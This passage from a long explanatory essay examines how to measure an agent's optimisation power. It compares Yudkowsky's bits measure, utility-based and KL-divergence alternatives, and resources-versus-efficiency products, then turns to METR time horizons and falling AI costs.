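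Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, meets both invariance requirements and convex-linearity, but fails the other three. The example of Ann and Ben shows that it fails strict monotonicity. It also isn't continuous. Suppose burnt dinners gradually become more appealing. Ann's score stays at 0.58 bits until a burnt dinner is exactly as good as a plain one, then drops to 0. Finally, the measure gives a positive score to an agent that changes nothing.

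Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* shows how little room the requirements leave. A measure meets all six if and only if it is the expected value of the agent's own utility function, with the zero set at the default expected utility and a unit that doesn't depend on how we happened to write the utilities down. In symbols,

OP = (expected utility with the agent − default expected utility) / s,

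where s is the chosen unit. It could be the gap in utility between the best dinner and the worst, which is 4. The default expected utility is 7/3, so Ann scores (3 − 7/3)/4, or about 0.17, and Ben scores about −0.08. This puts them in the right order, but so does expected utility.

The proof starts with convex-linearity, which gives each outcome a score and makes an action's score the expected value of its outcomes' scores. The outcome scores therefore behave like a utility function. By strict monotonicity, these scores must rank every gamble as the agent's utility function does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so the outcome scores are the agent's utilities on some scale. The requirement about unchanged expected utility fixes the zero, the two invariance requirements stop the unit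 from depending on the original scale, and continuity makes the unit vary smoothly. Conversely, any measure of this form meets all six requirements.

This doesn't strictly prove that no good measure exists. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should lead to insights that are hard to get from utility alone. A cleverly chosen unit might still do that, but they took the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure could satisfy all seven requirements.

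### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity but keeps the other five properties. It starts with how much the agent has disturbed the default distribution, regardless of the agent's goal. It then counts only the smallest disturbance that would have achieved the same expected utility or better, and treats the rest as wasted.

Garrabrant's measure needs a way to say how far apart two distributions are, for which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q it is

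D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

For each outcome, you take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under q, then average the results using the probabilities in p. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is the average number of extra bits you need to encode outcomes that follow p with a code designed for q. D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) are usually different, so the divergence isn't a true distance.

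Take an agent with two possible outcomes, good and bad. By default the good one has a probability of 1/8, and the agent raises it to 1/2. Any distribution that does as well must give the good outcome at least 1/2, and the nearest to the default is the one that gives it exactly 1/2. The published formula puts the default first, so the score is

(1/8) log₂ (1/4) + (7/8) log₂ (7/4) = 0.46 bits.

Swapping the two distributions would give a score of 0.60 bits. The order matters more if the agent makes the good outcome certain. The published version then gives an infinite score, because the bad outcome was possible under the default but is now impossible. The reversed version may be preferable because it gives 3 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's formula.

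Yudkowsky's measure gives the good outcome 3 bits and the bad one 0, so an agent that raises the chance of the good one to 1/2 has an expected score of 1.5 bits. If the agent changes nothing, the good outcome still happens one time in eight, and the expected score is 0.375 bits. Garrabrant's measure gives 0 in that case, as required.

The measure also gives the cooks sensible scores. Ann's plain dinners have an expected utility of 3, but she could have reached that just by shifting the odds to 1/6 for burnt, 1/3 for plain and 1/2 for good, so she scores only 0.14 bits. Ben has lowered expected utility. In such cases the score is the size of the smallest disturbance that would bring the agent's results back up to the default level, counted as negative, which gives Ben −0.02 bits.

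If we give up convex-linearity, single outcomes no longer have scores. We can score Ben's habit of gambling, but not tonight's dinner. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information. The lack of scores for single outcomes would be awkward for someone investigating one incident with no idea what else the agent might have done.

The measure also doesn't really answer Armstrong's objection. If the computer is certain to find the courier's shortest route, the published version gives it an infinite score, and the reversed version gives it more than 100 bits. Neither score would change if the shortest route saved two seconds instead of two minutes. Garrabrant's measure uses utility to determine which distributions are good enough, but it still counts disturbance.

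### Is an ordering enough?

Altair later came to think that optimisation doesn't need utility. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that a system is optimising if its state moves up an ordering, and that only agents need utility functions, because they have to choose between gambles. Natural selection doesn't involve such choices, because mutations arise at random and some of the organisms die.

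On this view, requirements about expected utility were the wrong test for Yudkowsky's measure. That seems reasonable for natural selection, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* shows a problem with comparing agents this way. One agent reaches the best of four outcomes half the time and the third best otherwise. Another reaches the second best 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time. We can't tell from the ordering alone which is the better optimiser.

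Yudkowsky's formula does give an answer, but it depends on the default probabilities. If all four outcomes are equally likely by default, the agent that gambles on the best outcome scores 1.21 bits and the other agent scores 0.99. If the default probabilities are instead 45%, 5%, 10% and 40%, from best to worst, the gambling agent scores 0.94 bits and the other agent still scores 0.99, even though nobody values the outcomes any differently.

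The same difficulty arises when we judge agents by the states they pass through over time. If we can only rank states, we can compare two agents by their best, worst or median state, but we can't average the states. One reply is that only the final state matters, since it will contain a trace of anything worth remembering about the earlier ones. This works if the state includes the agent's memory, but less well if we have separated the agent from its surroundings.

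Yudkowsky suggested in *Measuring Optimization Power* that if we know an agent's utility function and the likely consequences of its plans, we can ask how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This measure handles gambles and doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. But a plan in the top thousandth still scores about 10 bits whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest.

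### Ease, difficulty and usefulness

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel themselves consider whether expected utility was the right measure all along. Shannon had to derive information from probability because probability doesn't measure information directly, whereas utility already measures how well an agent has done by its own standards.

One reader of their earlier post proposed replacing bits with a sensible unit. For a weak optimiser, we could count how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely the default utilities are spread) expected utility has risen above the default. Ann scores about 0.4 on this scale. For a strong optimiser, we could use the share of the possible improvement that it achieves, from 0 for no better than the default to 1 for the best possible. Ann also scores 0.4 on this scale, and a cook who always made the good dinner would score 1. The courier's computer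 would score 1 and the courier perhaps 0.98, which is much closer to what Armstrong wanted.

These scores are harder to compare across agents with different goals than they seem. Another reader imagined two agents that are identical except that one has an easy task and the other an impossible one. The first would score 1 and the second 0, but swapping their tasks would reverse the scores. A score therefore depends on the agent's goal and situation as well as on the agent.

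The opposite reply is that optimisation power should measure how difficult an outcome is to bring about, whether or not it is desirable. A reader of *Optimisation Measures* gave the example of someone who wants to maximise her income. She could take a menial job, or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under strict monotonicity the job scores higher, but the reader saw no reason to think it takes more optimisation power than the robbery.

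He was told that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. Being able to rob banks isn't so impressive if you don't enjoy it or make much money from it. I think both uses are legitimate and need different measures. An employer choosing between two candidates wants to know how useful their work would be, while a bank designing a vault needs to know what a robber could do, including things no sensible robber would currently bother with.

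### Work since 2023

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) address the related question of how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given goal. For each level of expected utility the agent could reach, they work out the most random behaviour that would reach it. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the agent does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

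In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change either score, because the same patterns of behaviour remain available.

This solves the problem of the arbitrary scale by leaving the size of the gain out of the score, so a small gain counts the same as a large one. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four in an experiment on a small grid, the best possible agent's score for pursuing that goal fell, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying.

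Other researchers have fixed the scale by convention. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimisation power as a number k that controls how strongly an agent shifts the default distribution. When k is zero, the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the expected value of the agent's target never falls, and in the limit it approaches the highest possible value. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each outcome's default probability by e raised to the power of k times the outcome's utility, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

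Raising the probability of a good outcome from 1/8 to 1/2 in this way requires a k of about 1.95 if the good outcome has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0. If we instead set the good outcome's utility to 2, the same shift requires a k of only 0.97. Cross and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in two of their three models by scaling all utilities from 0 to 1. Even then, k isn't a general measure of power, because their definition also allows an optimiser that jumps straight to the best outcome as soon as k is above zero. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly uses a parameter for optimisation pressure, with a soft constraint that keeps the agent's behaviour close to a default.

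McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether the choice of reward has to be arbitrary, and proposes a standard one. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) instead accepts that value exists only relative to a goal, as energy does relative to a frame of reference. It defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. This rate may be useful, but it doesn't put agents with different goals on a common scale.

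### Whose gain?

All these measures use the agent's own utility function, which is a further problem if we use them to judge danger. Suppose a mining company could raise its profits by a thousandth by diverting a river, and that this would flood a village. A measure that counted only how much better the outcome was for the company would give the diversion a very low score, despite the harm to the villagers. So Armstrong's example isn't quite as reassuring as it looks, because a solution that is only slightly better for an AI could be much worse for everyone else.

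Armstrong also suggested using measures designed to keep an AI's impact small in reverse, to detect large departures from the status quo. The first half of Garrabrant's method is similar, since it measures disturbance before considering any goal. Such a measure could detect the flooded village if the outcomes we list distinguish a flooded village from a dry one. It would also detect an asteroid, which isn't optimising anything, and it would give a cured disease and a new epidemic the same score if they changed the probabilities equally. To distinguish the cure from the epidemic, we would need to include the utilities of the people affected, which also have arbitrary zeros and units.

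## How do resources and efficiency combine into optimisation power?

A high score, in bits or in utility, doesn't show how many resources an agent used to get it. In October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power, in bits, by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest judging a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. The suggestion reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said we should count lines of code as lines spent rather than lines produced.

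If we turn Yudkowsky's proposal round, we get

optimisation power = resources × efficiency.

Suppose an agent gets 20 bits of optimisation power from 10 hours of work. Its efficiency is 2 bits an hour, and multiplying that by 10 hours gives 20 bits by definition, so we can't learn anything new from the multiplication alone. But if efficiency stays roughly the same when resources change, we could test an agent with few resources and predict its optimisation power with many.

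### Two ways of searching

Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each either up or down, so there are 1,048,576 possible settings. Each switch has one position that gives better output, and each matters half as much as the one before it. An engineer wants the best output she can get, and every test run uses the same amount of resources.

She could choose settings at random and keep the best one. The best of N random settings is typically in about the top 1/N of all settings, which scores about log₂ N bits. So 1,024 runs give her about 10 bits. (The average is nearly a bit higher, because a few lucky searches do much better.) Doubling the runs to 2,048 adds only one bit, and she would need about a million runs to reach 20 bits.

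She could instead test the switches one at a time. After one run to see how the machine performs, she flips the first switch, runs the machine again, and flips the switch back if the output got worse. She then does the same with each of the others. Each run after the first settles one switch, which halves the number of settings left and guarantees her one more bit. She therefore needs 21 runs to reach 20 bits. Apart from the first run, the product holds for this method until all 20 switches are right, after which more runs add nothing.

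| Runs | Random choice | One switch at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits (0.33 a run) | 9 bits (0.9 a run) |
| 21 | 4.4 bits (0.21 a run) | 20 bits (0.95 a run) |
| 1,024 | 10 bits (0.01 a run) | 20 bits (0.02 a run) |
| 1,048,576 | about 20 bits (0.00002 a run) | 20 bits (0.00002 a run) |

Someone who tested random choice for ten runs and assumed constant efficiency would predict 340 bits from 1,024 runs, even though the highest possible score on the machine is 20.

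The second method also depends on the machine. If it did nothing until every switch was right, the engineer would learn nothing from flipping one switch and would have to try whole settings until one worked. A reader made the same point in the discussion under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*: a searcher can adjust after each attempt if the test grades answers on a scale, but not if it only passes or fails them. Efficiency therefore depends on both the agent and the task.

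Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, uses the product to predict whether an agent can afford a task:

cost = (bits needed / bits gained per action) × cost per action.

If an agent needs 20 bits, and each action costs $5 and gains it 2 bits, it needs ten actions, which cost $50 in total. This is a rate of 0.4 bits per dollar, so spending $50 yields 20 bits.

Lutati assumes that gains shrink as a search goes on, because early actions rule out more possibilities than later ones. The formula uses the first and largest gain, so it gives a lower limit on the average cost. The smallest gain determines an upper limit. If every action gains between 1 and 2 bits, the average cost in this example is at most $120. With random choice, the gains shrink towards zero, so they give no upper limit.

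The formal definition of "bits needed" is weak because it measures uncertainty about whether a given candidate is acceptable, which can never exceed 1 bit and approaches zero as solutions become very rare. The 20-bit example makes sense only if we measure uncertainty about where the solution is, as Lutati does when estimating costs in practice.

Lutati also tested the formula on 750 small networks, where programs had to colour the points with three colours so that no two linked points matched. On one set of 15-point networks, a program that chose at random took 47 steps on average, and one guided by the formula took 18. The predicted number of steps was 15, and the actual number never fell below the prediction. But every prediction Lutati reports equals the number of points, and colouring 15 points one at a time always takes at least 15 steps.

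### The trouble with dividing

Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing optimisation power by resources made little sense. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that his method was "very naive". He gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

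Random choice shows how large the difference could be. It takes about a trillion random tries to get 40 bits, so if each try took one operation, the first mind would need no skill. It would need two trillion tries to get 41 bits, and about a trillion trillion to get 80.

A production function would show how output changes with resources, including what one more unit of a resource adds. After 1,024 random runs, the engineer has averaged about 0.01 bits a run, but the next run will add only about 0.0014. Yudkowsky asked whether dividing extra output by extra resources was any less naive than dividing total output by total resources. The calculation is no more sophisticated, but it answers a different question. Someone deciding whether to pay for another run needs to know what that run will add, while someone comparing two finished projects may want the average.

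Resources are harder to measure when there are several kinds. A second excavator is little use to a builder without a second driver, so doubling the tools may not double the output. To add excavators, drivers and fuel into a single amount of resources, we need exchange rates between them. Market prices are the obvious choice, but Yudkowsky objected that hedge funds would then decide what resources are worth, and a society with stupid hedge funds would value them badly. We also can't use prices to measure how capable a whole economy is, because the economy itself sets them.

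The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has suggested that a well-organised agent should divide a resource such as computing power between its tasks so that it couldn't do better by moving a little from one task to another. This principle of balance helps the agent's designer more than an outside observer. If an agent would give up two units of processing power for one of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is really worth that much or whether the agent is bad at using its processors.

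Information is the hardest resource to count, because it isn't consumed when an agent uses it. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed that something is a resource only if it can serve more than one goal and using it for one makes it unavailable for another. By that test, the information in a mechanic's manual isn't a resource, but the hour he spends reading it is. This rule seems sensible, though it means counting knowledge as part of efficiency.

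Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering of minds. If one mind does better than another with the same resources, it ranks higher. If it does better but also uses more, we may be unable to rank them. Even when two minds have equal resources, their ranking can depend on how much they have. A gardener with a spade will finish a flower bed before a contractor has unloaded his digger, but the contractor will finish a field first. Another reader therefore suggested treating scalability, the ability to make use of extra resources, as a separate dimension of intelligence.

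### Does exhaustive search deserve full marks?

In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic named Tyler pointed out that if a measure ignores resources, the "best" algorithm will usually be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and picks the best. He saw no point in calling a measure optimisation power if it gave the highest score to "a brain-dead algorithm".

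Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's measure does take resources into account, because it scores the outcome the agent actually achieves. Suppose someone will smash an AI in a year unless it has produced something. If the AI is still searching when the year is up, it scores zero.

Tyler largely accepted this, but said somebody still had to specify the limits, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different scores. For example, a computer that checks a billion random options a second will reach about 39 bits in ten minutes and 58 bits in ten years. Armstrong saw no difficulty as long as the score belongs to a particular system, made up of the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it. The problem arises only if we want to score an algorithm by itself.

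Armstrong is right about what the bits measure, but his answer merges resources and efficiency, which the product was supposed to separate. A score of 58 bits could come from an ingenious program or from a crude one left running for ten years. To find out which, we would have to run different programs on the same machine for the same time, or run one program with different amounts of computing resources.

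Another of Armstrong's readers raised a problem that remains even if the resources are equal. Suppose one program finds the number that, added to 17, gives 52. A second program finds which statements in a complicated logical formula must be true and which false to make the whole formula true. We can choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, so both programs score the same number of bits. But subtraction is easy, and no known method solves every logic problem of this kind quickly.

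We can distinguish a program that can only subtract from one that can quickly solve any logic problem by testing them on more tasks. The second program can also subtract, because we can rewrite subtraction as a logic problem. Yudkowsky responds to such cases by asking how hard it would be to find the method. That gives more credit for inventing a fast way to solve logic problems than for inventing subtraction, but the credit goes to the method's inventor, who may not be the agent using it.

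### Where does the agent end?

If the score belongs to a particular system, we have to decide what is part of that system. Consider a safe-breaker in a prison cell. Her power to open safes has fallen to almost nothing because she has lost resources, namely her tools and her freedom to move. Her efficiency hasn't changed, because she is as skilled as she was before she was imprisoned. We can measure it only by asking what she would do if someone gave her a safe and a drill.

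Physical disability is harder to classify. If the baseline is random signals from the brain, a spinal injury does not change a person's score, but an equally disabling stroke lowers it because the damage is in the brain. Critics of this baseline found it odd that two people with the same disability would get different scores. The difference follows from treating the brain as the agent and the rest of the body as equipment.

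When an agent uses tools or hired help, it is hard to say how much of the optimisation to credit to the agent. Suppose a client pays an architect to design a house, and the result scores 30 bits. The client would have had a much worse house without the architect, who would have had nothing to build without the client. Each can fairly claim most of the 30 bits, but we can't add their claims together to get 60 bits of optimisation. Unlike a drill, the architect also has preferences of her own, and might resign or design the house she has always wanted to build. Counting her work as a resource therefore assumes that the client can direct it.

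*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns irreversible information processing, such as erasing data, into physical work towards a goal. The result always depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, and the paper accepts that no single boundary is correct. The same seems true of optimisation power. An employer comparing two draughtsmen should leave out the office computers, since either of them would use the same ones. Someone who wants to know what a construction company could do should include its computers, cranes, staff and overdraft.

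### Each factor produces the other

Even with a fixed boundary, an agent can convert resources into efficiency, and efficiency into resources, over time. Suppose a locksmith who can open two locks an hour spends £500 on a course, and afterwards can open four. She has turned money into efficiency. When she buys a van with the extra earnings, she turns some of that efficiency into a resource.

This makes it hard to decide how far back to count. She is very efficient if we count only the time she spends at the customer's door, but less so if we include the course, though we should spread the time it took over every lock she will ever open. Yudkowsky counts a long history when he compares natural selection with human engineers. He claims that people would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology if they had 3.85 billion years and could run 10⁴⁴ experiments.

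The same difficulty affects Hanson's point that wealth also lets people achieve unlikely goals. A fortune may come from earlier skill or from an inheritance, and its owner's present achievements don't show which. We could learn more by giving two people the same fortune and seeing what each did with it.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* describes how gains compound when an agent's success in one round gives it a larger budget for the next. Suppose the budget is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by 40% each round. The average gain is 5% a round, but one rise and one fall turn $100 into $90, and over many rounds the agent will almost certainly lose nearly everything. The average logarithm of the budget's growth factor reflects this decline, because it is negative here. An agent that turns power into resources therefore has to avoid large losses as well as make gains.

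How much a growing budget adds to optimisation power depends on the method. If the engineer's budget of runs doubles every year, random choice gains her about one bit a year. A method that gains one bit from each run doubles the number of bits it gains every year, as long as the task has enough bits left. But the biggest improvement may come from using some of the budget to find a better method. By changing from random choice to testing one switch at a time, she reduces the number of runs needed to gain 20 bits from about a million to 21.

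### Should cost count at all?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, deliberately left cost out of their measure. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, such as a game, that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. We add up the agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, giving less weight to the complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth.

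The formula gives higher scores to agents that can do well at many different tasks. Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of what has happened after each action and usually repeats whichever action has led to the most reward.

Legg and Hutter thought that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence was "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limited resources, the definition needn't mention the fact. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to say that machines built with it were not intelligent just because they exceeded the old limits. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

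One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar objection with two computers. A supercomputer thinks at a third-grade level, while a phone thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. These examples show that efficiency alone is a poor measure of ability, but not that we can ignore it. Legg and Hutter agree that a key goal of AI research is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computation.

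Universal intelligence leaves out the resources an agent uses, which limits what we can learn from it. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the agent spends thinking. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future, gets the highest possible score even though no computer could run it. Armstrong could answer Tyler by pointing to a deadline, but universal intelligence has no such deadlines.

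Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program that describes each environment. The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language those programs are written in. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard (2008) showed that their measure is biased unless we restrict that choice.

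Resource rationality takes the opposite approach and focuses on the resources that thinking uses. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, describes it as combining decision theory, which studies the best choice, with the theory of computation, which studies what it takes to work that choice out. We specify what it means for things to go well for an agent and what its limits are, then ask how it can do best within them. Thinking takes time and energy, so a rational agent will sometimes choose not to deliberate. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) likewise recommends that an AI system vary its effort according to how uncertain it is, how much more information would help and what else it could be doing.

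Suppose each bit is worth $10 to our engineer, each run costs 10 cents, and she can search only at random. (Bits don't usually have a fixed value, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) She should stop after about 144 runs, when another run would cost about as much as it earns. By then she will have spent $14 on 7.2 bits, worth $72. If she continued to 1,024 runs, she would have spent $102 on 10 bits, worth $100.

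Stopping early is the better decision, even though it yields fewer bits. Resource rationality therefore measures how well an agent uses its resources, not how much it could achieve. If the price of a run fell to one cent, the same engineer would continue to about 1,440 runs and reach 10.5 bits without improving her method.

Other recent papers still propose a single measure of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems play unfamiliar games, and efficiency is measured only by the number of moves needed to solve each game. This makes it easy to compare people with machines, but it leaves out any computation done between moves.

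In *CPR-IE*, Jiang (2026) divides a score for compression and prediction by a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the resources used. In the simplest version, raising the resources from one reference unit to a thousand lowers the score by a factor of less than 5, whereas dividing by the resources themselves would lower it by a factor of 1,000. Changing its exponents can also change which system ranks first, so Jiang calls the formula a constructed measure and "not a universal law". According to *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), measures of energy efficiency are necessary but not sufficient, because they must distinguish useful internal structure from structure that is merely abundant.

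### Bits left over and value gained

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure how many bits of hints you would have to send a whole AI system for it to produce an answer you already know. If the system already gives that answer a probability of 1/8, you need to send 3 bits. The system includes the AI model, its tools, its sources of information and its computing budget, so this measure is close to what Armstrong had in mind.

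Qin and Zhang can then measure how much each component contributes. On questions from a standard test, a language model needed an average of 24.5 bits of hints without useful documents and 6.2 bits with the relevant ones. The relevant documents therefore saved 18.3 bits, typically making the right answer about 320,000 times as probable. Irrelevant documents saved only 3 bits on average, and on 24 of the 100 questions they increased the number of bits needed. In another experiment, a program that listed the legal moves in chess saved 3.3 bits a move without any change to the model.

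This method can detect progress that a success rate would miss. If a new tool raises the chance of success from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 2¹⁰, the system still fails almost every time, but the tool has saved 90 bits.

The value assigned to each component can depend on the order in which you add them. If a sailor needs both a chart and a compass to find a harbour, whichever she gets second receives all the credit. Qin and Zhang acknowledge this dependence on order, which means that a component's value isn't a fixed property of that component.

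They also varied the number of summaries a program tried. The program summarised a short story several times and kept the summary that gave the shortest description from which the system could reconstruct the story's essentials. The description took 175.3 bits with eight summaries and 127.5 with 64, and the three doublings shortened it by 21, 16 and 10 bits in turn. Choosing the best of several candidates is the engineer's first method, so by Yudkowsky's measure each doubling adds about one bit of optimisation power, but each doubling improved the description less than the one before.

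The experiments were small, and Qin and Zhang warn against applying the numbers to deployed systems. In the budget experiment, the search program also had access to the original story. Their method needs a known answer, or at least a reliable way to check one, so it would be hard to apply to an agent with open-ended goals.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* proposes a general law for how resources turn into progress towards a goal. An agent divides its budget among the parts of its goal, and the value it gets is the sum of k ln e over those parts, where e is the amount it spends on a part and k is how much that part matters. If the goal has two parts and one matters three times as much as the other, the agent does best to give that part three-quarters of the budget. Each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of value.

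In a test of four language models, the least accurate gave the right answer 79% of the time and the most accurate 96%. But the least accurate model extracted 0.74 units of information per second of computing, while the most accurate extracted only 0.30. Ranking them by efficiency alone would have put the least accurate model first.

The theory also limits how fast an agent's gains can compound. Perceiving the world can raise the growth rate by at most the amount of information the agent receives. Earlier versions of the theory extended this limit to the combined growth of several agents, until outside reviewers found a counterexample. Two agents who each see the world perfectly can each grow at the maximum rate, so their combined growth exceeds the limit. The limit does apply if they pool their budgets and information and act as one, so this result also depends on where one agent ends and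 another begins.

The logarithm comes from assuming that changing the unit of resources changes every agent's value by a constant. The paper acknowledges that a different assumption would give a straight line by the same argument. Our engineer has already seen both, a logarithm when she chose at random and a straight line when she took the switches in order. The paper also excludes goals with a threshold, such as getting any output from a machine that does nothing until all 20 switches are right.

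## What do tests of AI systems show about resources and efficiency?

Nobody measures a deployed AI system's optimisation power in bits, because nobody knows the default probability of most of what it achieves. Testers use substitutes instead. For overall power, they record how long or difficult a task the system can complete. For resources, they count the computation used to train the system and produce each answer, or what that computation costs. For efficiency, they track how quickly the computation or money needed for a fixed result is falling.

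### Time horizons

The best-known substitute for overall power is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the AI. A system with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes.

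*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR built its time-horizon measure from 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort things into categories. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. Software engineers usually made about four attempts per task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

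METR then ran each AI system on the tasks several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each system's results. We can write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system's horizon is eight hours and its odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. It will complete half of the eight-hour tasks, two-thirds of the four-hour tasks and four-fifths of the two-hour tasks, but only a third of the 16-hour ones.

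METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

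The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long hard tasks take.

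Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain because METR had few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding more long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

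Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So time horizons can rank systems, but equal ratios between them don't always mean equal gains in ability.

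The horizon also doesn't separate resources from efficiency. It leaves out how long the AI ran and what the run cost, so a longer horizon could come from a better model, better tools or a bigger budget.

### Computation and money

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model needs about 2 × 10¹⁴. Training the model uses as much computation as producing 30 billion such answers. How much of the training computation to count towards a single job depends on how many jobs the model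 will do, as with the locksmith's course.

Leading companies rarely publish the numbers needed for this calculation, so outsiders often count chips instead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't measure how much computing any one model received.

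Money is easier to observe and covers every kind of resource, including staff. But a price also reflects the seller's profit or loss, so it can change while the amount of computation stays the same.

### How fast is a fixed result getting cheaper?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. They found the price fell about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science exam, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

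The price of a new level of performance fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins, not greater efficiency. A reader added that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

Cheaper hardware accounts for another part of the fall in price. Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computation is. If they are comparing compound rates, the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Better algorithms, smaller models and changes in what companies charge would together account for the remaining eight- or ninefold annual fall.

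*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found a much slower decline, of about half in a year after adjusting for quality. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, since newer models reason at length before answering and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Both findings can be right, because someone who wants last year's result can get it for far less, while someone who always buys the newest model may pay as much per task as before.

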